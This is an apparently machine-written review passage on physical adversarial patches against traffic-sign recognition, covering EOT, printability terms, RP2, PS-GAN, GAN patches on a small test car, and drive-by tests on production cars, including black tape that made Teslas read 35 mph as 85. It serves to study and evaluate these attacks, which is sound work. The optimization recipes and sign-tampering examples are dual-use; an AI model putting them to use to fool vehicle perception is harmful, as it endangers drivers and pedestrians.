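Most of the transfer results for traffic signs come from patches that researchers pasted into image files. The printer, road lighting, lens and sensor all alter a patch on a real sign before it reaches the network. An attack on a car therefore has to keep working after two changes: from the surrogate model to the target model, and from the image file to a photograph of the printed patch. Researchers have mostly studied the second change on models they had full access to, so a printed patch's success is often no evidence that it would transfer to another model.

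### What printing and photographing change

Inks cannot reproduce every colour that a screen shows, and two prints of the same file may differ. Light then changes the print's brightness and contrast. A simple model multiplies each pixel value c by a factor and adds an offset:

c' = a * c + b

With a = 0.6 and b = 20, patch pixels of 10 and 250 become 26 and 170, so the contrast between them falls from 240 grey levels to 144.

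Distance decides how much of the pattern the camera can record at all. In the simplest camera model, the width of a sign in the image is

w = f * W / Z

where W is the sign's real width, Z its distance and f the focal length expressed in pixels. With f = 2,000, a stop sign 0.76 m wide measures 200 pixels at 7.6 m and 20 pixels at 76 m. A patch a quarter as wide as the sign shrinks from 50 pixels to 5. Each camera pixel then averages many points of the print. If the pattern alternates between 0 and 250, the average is a flat 125, and the patch has turned into its own occlusion baseline. Defocus and motion blur average neighbouring points in the same way.

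Viewing the sign from the side multiplies its apparent width by the cosine of the viewing angle, so at 60° it looks half as wide as it does from straight ahead. The lens also bends straight lines, usually most strongly near the edge of the frame, where a roadside sign appears as the car draws level with it.

These effects usually weaken a patch as the camera moves away. In a test on 540 frames from a phone camera in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), the attacked detector's average precision rose from 60% to 85% as the distance grew from 0 to 9 m.

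### Averaging over many conditions

Attackers allow for these changes by simulating them during the search. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, named the method expectation over transformation (EOT). If t is a random transformation, such as a rotation combined with a change of brightness, the search looks for the altered image x' that maximizes

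E[ log P(y | t(x')) ] - λ E[ d(t(x'), t(x)) ]

Here y is the attacker's target class, and d measures the visible difference between the altered and original images after both undergo the same transformation. At each step the program draws several transformations at random and averages the resulting gradients. Brown and colleagues' patch objective is the first of these two terms.

The logarithm makes the search favour patches that work fairly well in every view. Suppose one patch gives the attacker's class a probability of 0.99 from the front and 0.01 from the side, and another gives 0.5 in both views. The average logarithm is -2.31 for the first and -0.69 for the second, so the second scores higher.

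Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on an ordinary image classifier with full access to it. They 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern designed to make the classifier label it "rifle", then photographed it 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled it "rifle" in 82 photographs, another wrong class in 16 and "turtle" in 2. For a baseball designed to be labelled "espresso", the corresponding counts were 59, 31 and 10. They included colour errors in their simulated transformations because colour accuracy varied between prints.

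A wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the image. A patch that has to look natural can't be changed as much, and the dog patch from Hu and colleagues' latent search lost most of its effect when they applied all their transformations. Attackers also choose narrower ranges than those in a real approach to a sign. The 2022 survey of physical attacks by Wang and colleagues lists common values, including rotations of up to 15° either way and scaling between 0.25 and 1.25. This scaling covers a fivefold range of sizes, while the stop sign in the example above grows tenfold.

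In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) tested which transformations matter by placing fixed patches in 3D reconstructions of real objects and rendering them from many viewpoints. Patches made without EOT had almost no effect once the view changed. Most of the gain came from geometric transformations such as rotation, scaling and perspective, while blur, noise and compression alone brought almost none.

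To check their reconstructions, Yuan and Zhang also printed patches and attached them to seven objects, including three road signs. Each trial was one photograph, and it succeeded if the classifier output the attacker's target class. The test was white-box because they had made the patches using the same classifier. The table compares the measured success rates with two predictions, one from the reconstruction and the other from the common practice of warping a flat patch and pasting it into the image.

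| Distance | Viewing angle | Measured in print | Predicted by pasting | Predicted by reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1 to 3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
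| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All | All | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

Pasting's estimate of the overall success rate is off by only 6.4 points because its errors cancel out. For close views from the side, it predicts 60% where the printed patches almost never worked. The reconstruction is much more accurate up to 3 m but overestimates the rate beyond that, and a car has to read signs from much further away. The high rate between 1 and 3 m at steep angles does not fit the general trend, but with only seven objects, a single one could be responsible.

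### Printable colours and smooth patterns

Two further terms in the objective deal with the printer and the sensor. Both come from Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, who fooled face recognition with printed spectacle frames in *Accessorize to a crime* (2016). The frames had to be printable on an ordinary shop-bought printer, as the same group explains in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018).

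The non-printability score (NPS) penalizes colours that the printer cannot reproduce. For a set P of printable colours, it is

NPS = Σ over colours c in the patch of [ Π over p in P of |c - p| ]

The product is zero if c equals any printable colour. For a printer limited to three greys, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a patch colour of 0.5 scores 0, and 0.7 scores 0.6 * 0.2 * 0.2 = 0.024. A colour of 1.0 scores higher, at 0.9 * 0.5 * 0.1 = 0.045, although it is closer to a printable grey than 0.7 is. The score therefore pushes colours towards printable ones, but it only roughly measures how far the printed colour will be from the intended one.

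The other term is total variation, the smoothness measure in Hu and colleagues' search. It helps in print because a camera is unlikely to capture extreme differences between neighbouring pixels. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) went further and forced the pattern into areas of uniform colour during the search, so that averaging would destroy less of it. On digital images, their two patches reduced the average precision of a pedestrian detector, YOLOv2, to 16.3% and 22.2%. The older conspicuous patch by Thys and colleagues reduced it to 25.0%, and random noise left it at 92.2%.

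For the physical test, Bagley and colleagues showed the patches on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures. This kept the pose, light and position the same for every patch. Between 2 and 9 m, their patches usually suppressed detection more than the older patch did. The attacks generally weakened with distance, but some results jumped sharply from one distance to the next. Bagley and colleagues call physical performance "erratic".

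It is unclear how much either term contributes. Yuan and Zhang found that both mainly affect printability or smoothness and do little to widen the range of views in which a patch works. But they compared rendered patches, not printed ones, so their comparison could not have shown a benefit from printable colours.

### RP2's stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, combined several of these methods in RP2, short for Robust Physical Perturbations. RP2 looks for the pattern δ that minimizes

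λ || M * δ || + NPS + E[ J(f(x_i + T_i(M * δ)), y) ]

The mask M confines the pattern to graffiti-like shapes on the sign. The loss J falls as the classifier f becomes more confident in the attacker's class y. The transformation T_i rotates or scales the pattern to match the sign in image x_i. The images include real photographs taken at different distances and angles and in different light, because Eykholt and colleagues expected synthetic transformations alone to miss some physical effects.

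The researchers attacked two classifiers they had built themselves. LISA-CNN distinguished 17 types of American sign with 91% accuracy. GTSRB-CNN reached 95.7% on German signs, with American stop signs in place of the German ones. In the stationary test, the researchers photographed each altered sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, at 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 m) and up to 60° at the closest distance. An attack succeeded if the classifier assigned the altered sign to the attacker's chosen class and had correctly classified the clean sign from the same position.

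The drive-by test used a phone camera mounted on a car, which drove towards a stop sign from about 250 feet (76 m) away at up to 20 miles per hour. A classifier then labelled every tenth frame.

| Altered sign | Classifier | Stationary photographs | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, full printed poster | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Stop sign, abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
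| Stop sign, graffiti-style stickers | LISA-CNN | 10 of 15 | |
| Right-turn sign, printed poster | LISA-CNN | 11 of 15 | |
| Stop sign, abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 12 of 15 | 87.5% |

Eykholt and colleagues showed that a printed pattern can keep working while the camera moves, which earlier researchers had doubted. It is less clear how far the result extends to a car. Eykholt's team cropped every image by hand before classification, so they did not test the attack against a detector. With partly random crops, the share of images classified as the attacker intended fell to about 70% for LISA-CNN and 60% for GTSRB-CNN. Cropping and resizing also remove much of the effect of distance. The graffiti-style stickers failed five times, all at 5 or 10 feet and none from further away.

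The samples are also small. If the true success rate were 82%, all fifteen trials would still succeed about 5% of the time. The control was a clean sign, which was easy to classify in both tests. A sign with plain stickers in the same places would have shown how much the pattern itself contributed.

RP2 was a white-box attack, and Eykholt and colleagues called its black-box performance "an open question". They justified full access to a vehicle's model partly by assuming that an attacker could reverse-engineer a close copy of it. Wang, Xie and colleagues later found no effective general way to do this for commercial TSR. They and others have since tried attacks of this kind on production cars.

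*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) includes a small test of transfer. It used RP2 to make two printed bars covering about 19% of a "Speed Limit 35" sign, without using the deployed networks to optimize them. Four ordinary classifiers, each tested at four distances from 0.76 to 4.58 m, classified the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases. The test does not separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering about a fifth of the sign.

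### PS-GAN's printed speed limit sign

Liu and colleagues tested PS-GAN outdoors in one experiment. They photographed a "Speed Limit 20" sign 64 times, at distances of 1, 3 and 5 m and at five angles between -30° and 30°. The target classifier classified 86.7% of these photographs correctly. They then "further trained" PS-GAN, generated four patches from drawings of aircraft carriers, printed them on an office printer and stuck them on the sign. In new photographs taken at the same distances and angles, average accuracy fell to 17.2%.

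The drop of 69.5 points is close to the 77 points that PS-GAN achieved on digital GTSRB images, so printing weakened the attack only slightly at these distances. The exact sample size is uncertain. No count out of 64 gives 86.7%, since 55 correct answers make 85.9% and 56 make 87.5%. Thirteen out of 15 would fit, and 15 is also the number of combinations of distance and angle.

The experiment shows black-box transfer only if the generator's extra training used a different model from the one tested. PS-GAN's generator learns from the gradients of the model it attacks, but Liu and colleagues do not name the classifier in the printed test or say which model supplied the gradients for the extra training. They do call the tested classifier the target model, their term for the network F inside the training loop. This suggests that the generator trained against the same classifier it was tested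 on, which would make the attack semi-white-box. The experiment is good evidence that PS-GAN patches survive printing, but it is not evidence that they fool an unknown model in print.

Liu and colleagues also did not test a printed copy of the unaltered drawing, which they had used as a control in the digital test. The drawing had little effect on digital sign images, so a printed copy would probably not account for most of the 69.5 points. But they do not give the size of the printed patches, and a larger sticker would hide more of the number.

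In the published examples, the wrong answers vary with the camera position and include "No Entry", "Slippery Road" and a 60 speed limit. Each counts as a success for a non-targeted attack on single photographs. A system that combines several frames before reporting a sign might find no stable answer, so the driver would be more likely to see no speed limit than a particular false one.

### GAN patches on a small test car

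D'Urso and colleagues used one detector to make a patch, then printed the patch and tested it on a different detector. The second was the stop sign detector of a Quanser QCar, a small research vehicle with a front camera and an onboard computer.

They first built a training set, CompGTSRB, to match this camera. They photographed backgrounds with the QCar, removed the lens distortion by calibration and pasted in GTSRB signs at random positions and sizes. They matched each sign's brightness to its background, then restored the lens distortion. They trained two detectors on these images. YOLOv5m, a medium-sized network, served as the surrogate, and the smaller YOLOv5n ran on the car.

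The patches came from Hu and colleagues' search of BigGAN's latent space and showed a peacock, a dog and a bear. For each subject, D'Urso and colleagues kept the patch that most lowered YOLOv5m's confidence in the stop sign. They printed the three patches and compared them with plain white and black squares of the same sizes. They tested each of these five designs on the sign in three sizes and three positions, at five distances from 0.30 to 0.90 m, for a total of 225 combinations. For each combination, they kept the car and the sign still for 15 seconds and recorded YOLOv5n's confidence in every frame.

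The next table gives the drop in average confidence for the largest size, averaged over the three positions.

| Distance | Clean sign | White square | Black square | Peacock | Dog | Bear | Mean, squares | Mean, GAN patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.779 | 0.270 | 0.232 | 0.359 | 0.323 | 0.358 | 0.251 | 0.347 |
| 0.38 m | 0.711 | 0.243 | 0.264 | 0.293 | 0.307 | 0.301 | 0.254 | 0.300 |
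| 0.45 m | 0.851 | 0.132 | 0.079 | 0.035 | 0.147 | 0.142 | 0.106 | 0.108 |
| 0.60 m | 0.786 | 0.060 | 0.146 | 0.092 | 0.041 | 0.106 | 0.103 | 0.080 |
| 0.90 m | 0.899 | 0.088 | 0.019 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.054 | 0.009 |

At 0.30 m, the GAN patches lowered confidence by 0.347 on average and the plain squares by 0.251, so covering part of the sign accounts for about 72% of the effect and the pattern for the remaining 0.096. At 0.45 m, the two averages were equal. At 0.60 m, the black square lowered confidence more than any of the three GAN patches, and at 0.90 m both squares did.

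The pattern is clearer with the smaller patches. The differences below are the average drop for the GAN patches minus the average drop for the squares, so a negative number means the squares worked better.

| Distance | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.38 m | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 0.45 m | -0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.60 m | -0.01 | -0.05 | -0.02 |
| 0.90 m | 0.00 | -0.01 | -0.04 |

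The small squares hardly affected the detector at 0.30 m, while the small GAN patches lowered its confidence by 0.18. This is the experiment's best evidence that the optimized pattern itself had an effect. From 0.45 m onwards, the GAN patches showed no advantage over the squares at any size.

Differences of about 0.02 mean little here because D'Urso and colleagues give no measure of spread, and some small squares raised the confidence by as much as 0.022. Confidence in the clean sign also varies with distance in no clear pattern. In 8 of the 45 averaged results for the GAN patches, confidence was slightly higher than for the clean sign, although D'Urso and colleagues conclude that these patches reduce confidence "across configurations".

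A patch can also lower the detector's confidence without making it miss the sign. At 0.30 m, confidence averaged 0.42 with the large peacock patch and 0.51 with the white square. A system that reports signs above 0.5 would often miss the sign with the peacock patch but report it with the white square, while one with a threshold of 0.3 would usually report it in both cases. D'Urso and colleagues do not report how often the detector missed the sign, and they leave braking for later work.

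The distances are short even for a small car. The large patch covered 14.2% of the image at 0.30 m. Its share of the image shrinks with the square of the distance, so it would have covered about 1.6% at 0.90 m, where its effect had nearly vanished. In Zhu, Liang and colleagues' example of a road scene, an entire sign takes up about 0.2% of the frame. A camera with more pixels would partly make up for that difference.

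This was nevertheless an easy case of transfer. YOLOv5m and YOLOv5n belong to the same family and learned from the same labelled images, including backgrounds from the target's own camera, so they are likely to rely on similar features. Jalwana and colleagues' results suggest that transfer would have been harder with separate training data, and Hu and colleagues' results suggest the same for a target outside the YOLO family. Someone attacking a production car would have neither the manufacturer's images nor a smaller or larger version of its network.

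D'Urso and colleagues did not test the printed patches on the surrogate, YOLOv5m, so the weak result at longer distances does not show that transfer failed. If YOLOv5m also recognized the sign at 0.60 m, the patch lost its effect in printing and photography. If YOLOv5m did not recognize the sign, the patch still worked on the surrogate but failed to transfer to the target network.

### What a sound physical test reports

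A physical test of an adversarial patch needs a plain patch of the same size and material, in the same place, as a control. How much this control matters depends on the object. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a detector recognized a pedestrian holding a blank sheet of A4 paper with a confidence above 0.9 but missed the same person with a printed adversarial patch, so covering part of the body explained almost none of the patch's effect. On a stop sign, however, D'Urso and colleagues found that a plain white square had a large effect at close range. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) uses plain black and white stickers as its attack on traffic signs. It also describes an earlier attack that adjusts the placement and rotation of an everyday sticker without changing its picture. Ji and colleagues did not include a plain control in their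 printed test of edge patches.

A second useful control for a naturalistic patch is the same kind of picture without the optimization, which would be the original drawing for PS-GAN and an ordinary picture of a dog for latent search. Yuan and Zhang subtract the failures that occur without any patch under the same viewing conditions and call the remainder the attack gain. Subtracting the failures that occur with the plain or unoptimized picture instead would isolate the effect of the pattern.

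A test report should also state whether the attacker had access to the target's weights, outputs, training images, list of classes and camera. At least one target should differ from the surrogate in both architecture and training data. Testing both models on the digital and the printed patch gives four results, which show how much of the patch's effect is lost in printing and how much in transfer. Bagley and colleagues' work shows why both comparisons are necessary. On digital images, their patches lowered the average precision of DETR, a transformer they had not used in the search, to about 50%, compared with 78% for random noise. They repeated the black-box tests physically and write that the results "were not good enough to be reported". Leaving out such failures makes published attacks look more threatening than they are.

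Distance in metres is hard to compare between cameras, since a longer focal length enlarges the sign just as moving closer does. Reporting the sign's width in pixels, the viewing angle and the light lets others judge whether a camera in a car would capture the pattern equally well. D'Urso and colleagues report the patch's share of the image at the closest distance, which helps, but they don't report the sign's width.

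A test with a stationary camera also leaves out motion blur and the order of frames as a car approaches. At 50 km/h, a camera taking 30 frames per second moves 0.46 m between frames, so an approach from 76 m lasts about five and a half seconds and produces about 164 frames. An attack that fools the network in 80% of them may still fail if the other 20% come together at close range, where the sign is easiest to read. A drive-by test should therefore report when the system first recognizes the sign and how long each misclassification lasts, as well as the share of fooled frames.

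Frames from a single drive toward the sign are not independent trials, and neither are the hundreds of nearly identical frames that a parked car records in 15 seconds. Repetition has to include a new search from a different random start, a new print and a new mounting on the sign. In Bagley and colleagues' digital test, two patches were made in almost the same way, except that one search left out the non-printability score. They lowered the detector's average precision to 25.0% and 44.6%. Printing errors cannot explain the gap because neither patch was printed, and testing only one of them would have given a poor estimate of the method's usual effect.

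## Transfer attacks on production vehicles

A printed patch that fools a production car's network on many frames may still not change the dashboard display, because the car's software controls when to show a sign and how long to keep it in memory. Few groups have published tests on production cars, and the early tests covered very few car models.

### Early successes on single cars

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, describe their attack as the first successful physical attack on a commercial system. They trained two classifiers on the speed limit signs in GTSRB, computed altered signs that fooled these classifiers, and tried the signs on a car whose network they knew nothing about. The alterations spread over the whole sign rather than a patch of it, in shades of grey that might pass for wear or sun damage. They at first expected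 fewer than 5% of their signs to transfer, and they screened candidates by showing them to the car's camera on a television. They report that their signs fooled the car consistently in drive-by tests. Because the screening used the car's output, this was not strictly a transfer attack.

The better-known *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes 18 months of work by researchers at the security company McAfee. They first reproduced published attacks on their own sign classifier, which took its images from a webcam. Their stickers made it classify a stop sign as "Added Lane" and a 35 mph speed limit sign as 45 mph. It still classified the signs correctly when the researchers covered part of them or placed the stickers randomly, so covering the sign was not enough to explain the effect on this model.

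They then tried the stickers on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, which read signs with a Mobileye EyeQ3 camera system. The cars displayed the 35 mph limit as 85. McAfee describes the result as highly reproducible but gives no success rate in its announcement. The researchers then removed stickers until only one short strip of black tape remained on the first digit, and the display still showed 85.

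This is weaker evidence of transfer than it may seem. In the published examples, the cars made a different error from the webcam classifier, which read the altered sign as 45 while the Teslas read it as 85. The researchers also arrived at the final strip of tape by watching the car's display as they removed stickers, not by optimizing a pattern. This amounts to querying the target.

The tape may have worked because it made the 3 look like an 8. A Mobileye spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that even a person would read the modified sign as 85, and the company did not consider this an attack. McAfee says that many people who saw the sign did not realize it had been altered. Both statements can be true, because a person who reads 85 has no reason to suspect tape. If most people would read 85, the camera made the same mistake they would, so the result does not show a weakness specific to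 the camera.

The error could also affect the car's speed, because Tesla's cruise control could take its set speed from the recognized limit. With this feature on, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph. According to McAfee, the researchers braked well before it reached that speed, although MIT Technology Review reported that both cars "sped up 50 miles per hour". The effect seemed to occur only with the first version of the feature, and only if the driver activated it in a particular way.

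A 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera did not make the same error, though McAfee calls this testing "very limited". The test shows that a modification that works on one camera generation may fail on the next, but not how the newer camera would respond to a modification developed for it. Neither Tesla nor Mobileye announced plans to fix the older hardware. Mobileye said that autonomous vehicles would supplement cameras with other data, such as crowdsourced maps.

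Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, came closer to a strict transfer attack on a car. Their attack, which other researchers call FTE, used patterns optimized on YOLOv5, with blur and loss of resolution added to the usual simulated transformations. They report that one pattern hid a sign from a 2021 production car and another made the car misread a sign. They tested only one car, and according to Wang, Xie and colleagues, who asked them, they ran each attack only once, so the results cannot show how often such attacks fail.

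### Three attacks on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested the same attacks on several cars. They chose the three published hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests: FTE, SIB and a 2018 version of RP2 for detectors. None had public code, so the team rebuilt them with advice from the original authors. On the models used to make the patches, the rebuilt FTE, SIB and RP2 had success rates of 98.7%, 84.5% and 60.5%, compared with 98.8%, 60.5% and 63.5% in the original papers. Errors in the rebuilt attacks are therefore unlikely to explain failures on the cars.

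They developed each attack using two surrogate models, the one-stage detector YOLOv5 and the two-stage Faster R-CNN, and for two signs, a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. They tested four cars from a list of five 2023 and 2024 models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They do not reveal which four they tested or which car gave which result. One car recognized only stop signs, two recognized only speed limit signs, and one recognized both.

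The tests took place in afternoon sun on the roof of a car park. Each car started too far away to recognize even a clean sign and drove past at 5 mph. A run counted as a successful attack if the car did not display the sign when its driver needed it. That means before passing a stop sign but just after passing a speed limit sign, because these cars display a new limit only after passing the sign.

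The table gives the number of successful runs out of three. All the cars recognized the clean signs in every run.

| Attack and surrogate | Car 1, stop | Car 2, stop | Car 2, 25 mph | Car 3, 25 mph | Car 4, 25 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RP2, Faster R-CNN | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SIB, YOLOv5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SIB, Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
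| FTE, Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only 2 of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked. Both hid the stop sign from the same car in every run. The original papers report transfer rates of 18.9% for RP2, 46.1% for SIB and 89.8% for FTE, an average of 51.6%.

The two averages measure different things. The earlier papers mostly scored single frames, while Wang, Xie and colleagues scored whole drives. Eighteen of their 30 combinations also used a speed limit sign, whereas most earlier physical tests used only stop signs. Of the 12 stop sign combinations, 2 worked (16.7%), still far below the published average.

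The published transfer rates also poorly predicted which attack would work. FTE had the highest rate but failed on every car, although Jia and colleagues had reported success on one. RP2 had the lowest rate but produced one of the two successes. RP2 worked only when made on Faster R-CNN, and SIB only when made on YOLOv5, so no surrogate was better overall. An attacker who picked one attack and one surrogate in advance would most likely have failed even against the vulnerable car.

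Three runs are too few to rule out an occasional success. An attack that works in 30% of drives would fail all three runs about 34% of the time. Wang, Xie and colleagues argue that more runs would probably not have changed the results, because every run of a given combination had the same outcome. Thirty runs per sign would have taken at least ten hours, and the light would have changed too much. They did not test plain stickers of the same size, so we don't know how much the optimized patterns contributed to the two successes.

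The claim that the results apply to "at least 33.2%" of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023 is too strong. That figure counts sales from all five listed brands, but the study covered only four. The true share is between about 19% and 30%, depending on which brand is missing, and even that range assumes one model represents every car its brand sold.

None of the three attacks uses a GAN. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, describe RP2, SIB and FTE with one formula, a direct search for the patch p that minimizes

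E over s of [ L(M(p, O, s, B)) ]

Here M pastes the patch onto the sign O, scales the sign to s pixels and puts it into the background B, and L is the attack's loss. The formula contains no generator, discriminator or latent vector. Jia and colleagues mention a conditional GAN only as a method earlier researchers used to simulate how a print looks on camera. Morgulis and colleagues also optimized their signs directly, and McAfee's announcement mentions no GAN. D'Urso and colleagues' experiment remains the closest test of a GAN patch on a vehicle, but it used a small research car whose network closely resembled their surrogate.

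### How memory changes the odds

Wang, Xie and colleagues suspected that part of the gap came from what a car does after it detects a sign. To test this, they parked each car in front of a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds and drove past the spot. In every run, Cars 2, 3 and 4 behaved as if the sign were still there, and Car 1 did not. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a lost object for at most about three seconds. The three cars therefore seem to use spatial memorization, keeping a sign in memory until they pass its position.

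A hiding attack on such a car has to work during the whole approach, because a single period of recognition puts the sign into memory. For an appearing attack, one such period is enough. Suppose the car sees the sign from a distance d, drives at speed v and needs a time t to store a sign. The approach then contains

m = d / (v * t)

segments, each long enough for the car to store what it detects. If the attack succeeds in each segment with probability x, and the segments are independent, the chances of success over the whole approach are

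```
hiding     = x^m
appearing  = 1 - (1 - x)^m
```

The second line is the probability that the attack succeeds in at least one segment. With x = 0.5 and m = 5, the hiding attack succeeds in 0.5^5 = 3.1% of approaches and the appearing attack in 1 - 0.5^5 = 96.9%. If researchers averaged over frames instead, both attacks would have a success rate of 50%.

Success usually varies with distance. If researchers measure success rates f_1 to f_n in n equal distance bands, the scores become

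```
hiding score     = Π over i of f_i^(m/n)
appearing score  = 1 - Π over i of (1 - f_i)^(m/n)
```

A single weak band can greatly lower the score of a hiding attack. With rates of 0.9 and 0.4 in two bands and m = 4, the average rate is 0.65, but the hiding score is (0.9 * 0.4)^2 ≈ 0.13.

Wang, Xie and colleagues applied the scores to printed stop signs filmed outdoors from up to 30 m away. They tested each hiding attack on the model it was made for and on six others, including YOLOv8, DETR and two versions of Faster R-CNN. The frame averages in the table are the usual model-level success rates.

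| Hiding attack | Full access, frame average | Full access, system score | Transferred, frame average | Transferred, system score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |
| Average | 63.8% | 19.0% | 39.1% | 12.6% |

With memory, the estimated success of transferred hiding attacks falls from 39.1% to 12.6%. SIB's appearing attack had a transferred system score of 64.2%, about five times that of its hiding attack, although the frame averages had suggested that the hiding attack would score higher.

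RP2 and FTE seem to do better at the system level when transferred than with full access. This may be because each transferred score is an average over six models, which a few very vulnerable models can raise, rather than because transfer helps. Suppose a patch succeeds in 80% of frames on one model and 0% on another. With three segments, the average score is (0.8^3 + 0) / 2 = 25.6%, while a single model fooled in 40% of frames, the same average, would score 0.4^3 = 6.4%. Similarly, one vulnerable car produced both successes on the roof.

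The choice of score also affects how large a technical improvement appears. SIB puts one pattern inside another so that a false sign works both near and far. When Wang, Xie and colleagues added this design to RP2's appearing attack, the frame average rose by about 22 points. The system score rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler version had already succeeded at some point in nearly every modelled approach.

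These scores are estimates that depend heavily on t. The experiments show only that the cars can store a sign within one second. At 25 mph, a car covers 30 m in 2.7 seconds, so m is 2.7 if t is one second and 54 if t is 0.05 seconds. A hiding attack with a 90% success rate in every segment would hide the sign in 75% of approaches if t is one second, but in 0.3% if t is 0.05 seconds. An appearing attack with a 5% success rate in every segment would score 13% and 94%, respectively. The published scores average over 20 values of t in this range and over three speeds, so they do not describe any particular car.

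The formulas also use the share of fooled frames as the probability of success in a whole segment, which can overstate the chance of hiding a sign. If a patch fools every second frame, a one-second segment at 20 frames per second still contains ten frames in which the network detects the sign, and the car might store it every time. The assumption of independence can instead understate the chance. If a printed patch works throughout the approach in some light and not at all in other light, the chance of hiding the sign is close to x instead of x^m.

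Neither formula applies directly to a misclassification attack such as PS-GAN. If a car keeps the first class it stores, the attack has to work when the sign first becomes readable. If a later reading replaces an earlier one, the result depends on the last segment before a speed limit sign. Wang, Xie and colleagues did not test which rule the cars follow.

### What memory does not explain

Spatial memorization alone does not explain the results on the four cars. Car 1 had none, so it should have been the easiest to fool, but it recognized the stop sign in all 18 attacked runs. Car 2 had spatial memorization and was the only car that failed. Yet it recognized the attacked speed limit sign in every run, even though it used the same camera and a similar memory for both types of sign.

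Only one car lacked spatial memorization, so the comparison is limited. It still shows that a car can resist these attacks without spatial memorization, and that having it does not guarantee protection. The scoring may have made Car 1 look somewhat more robust than it was. An attack failed if the car displayed the stop sign before passing it, so even a brief display may have counted as a failure.

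The average score of 12.6% is consistent with the number of successes, since it implies about four working combinations out of 30, but not with their distribution. If every run had an independent 12.6% chance of success, only 0.2% of combinations would have three successes in a row, yet two of the 30 did. The outcome seems to have depended mainly on the particular patch, car and sign rather than on chance during the drive. The average would also be low if most commercial networks resisted these patches, with or without memory.

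Wang, Xie and colleagues say memory is potentially a major factor and suggest others. A manufacturer may tune a detector to avoid false alarms, which would make it more likely to miss an altered sign. Long development cycles may leave older networks in new cars, and customers' needs may lead a manufacturer to set different levels of accuracy for different signs. Differences in training data may matter too, as they did in Jalwana and colleagues' experiments. Stored map data probably did not protect the cars, because no map would include a temporary sign on a car park roof.

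The slow driving speed may have made the hiding attacks look weaker than they are at normal speeds. A car takes 13.4 seconds to cover 30 m at 5 mph, five times as long as at 25 mph. If t = 1 second and an attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each segment, it would hide the sign for the whole approach 24% of the time at 5 mph and 75% of the time at 25 mph. The two successful patches therefore passed a demanding test, and some of the patches that failed might do better at normal speeds. Faster driving also adds motion blur and changes how the system receives the sign, so only a test at those speeds could confirm this.

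Appearing attacks have had better results on real cars, as the formulas predict. Ma and colleagues' false signs appeared on the displays of two cars in nearly every run, and a diffusion-based attack from 2024 also made one Tesla model detect a false sign. However, these attacks used newer methods than RP2, SIB or FTE, so memory may not be the main reason for their success. No published study appears to have tested hiding and appearing versions of the same attack on the same production car.

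### From detection to braking

An automated car might still stop at a stop sign even if the sign does not appear on its dashboard. In 2023, before the tests on the four cars, Wang, Luo and colleagues studied whether missed detections would make a car run a stop sign. They printed full-sized stop signs carrying RP2, SIB or FTE patches and filmed them from the road at distances from 45 m down to 4 m. For each distance band, they measured how often the detector missed the sign. They then ran a driving simulator that dropped the sign from the detector's output at that rate. Tracking, planning and control software used the remaining detections to drive the simulated car. All the patches targeted known models, so the study did not test transfer.

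None of the attacks made the car cross the stop line in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, even though their average success rates across the distance bands ranged from 5.2% to 71.2%. The attacks mostly worked at long range and failed nearer the sign, where the car still had time to stop. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 m to brake, and between 15 and 20 m, YOLOv3 still detected the sign with the SIB patch in 90.4% of frames.

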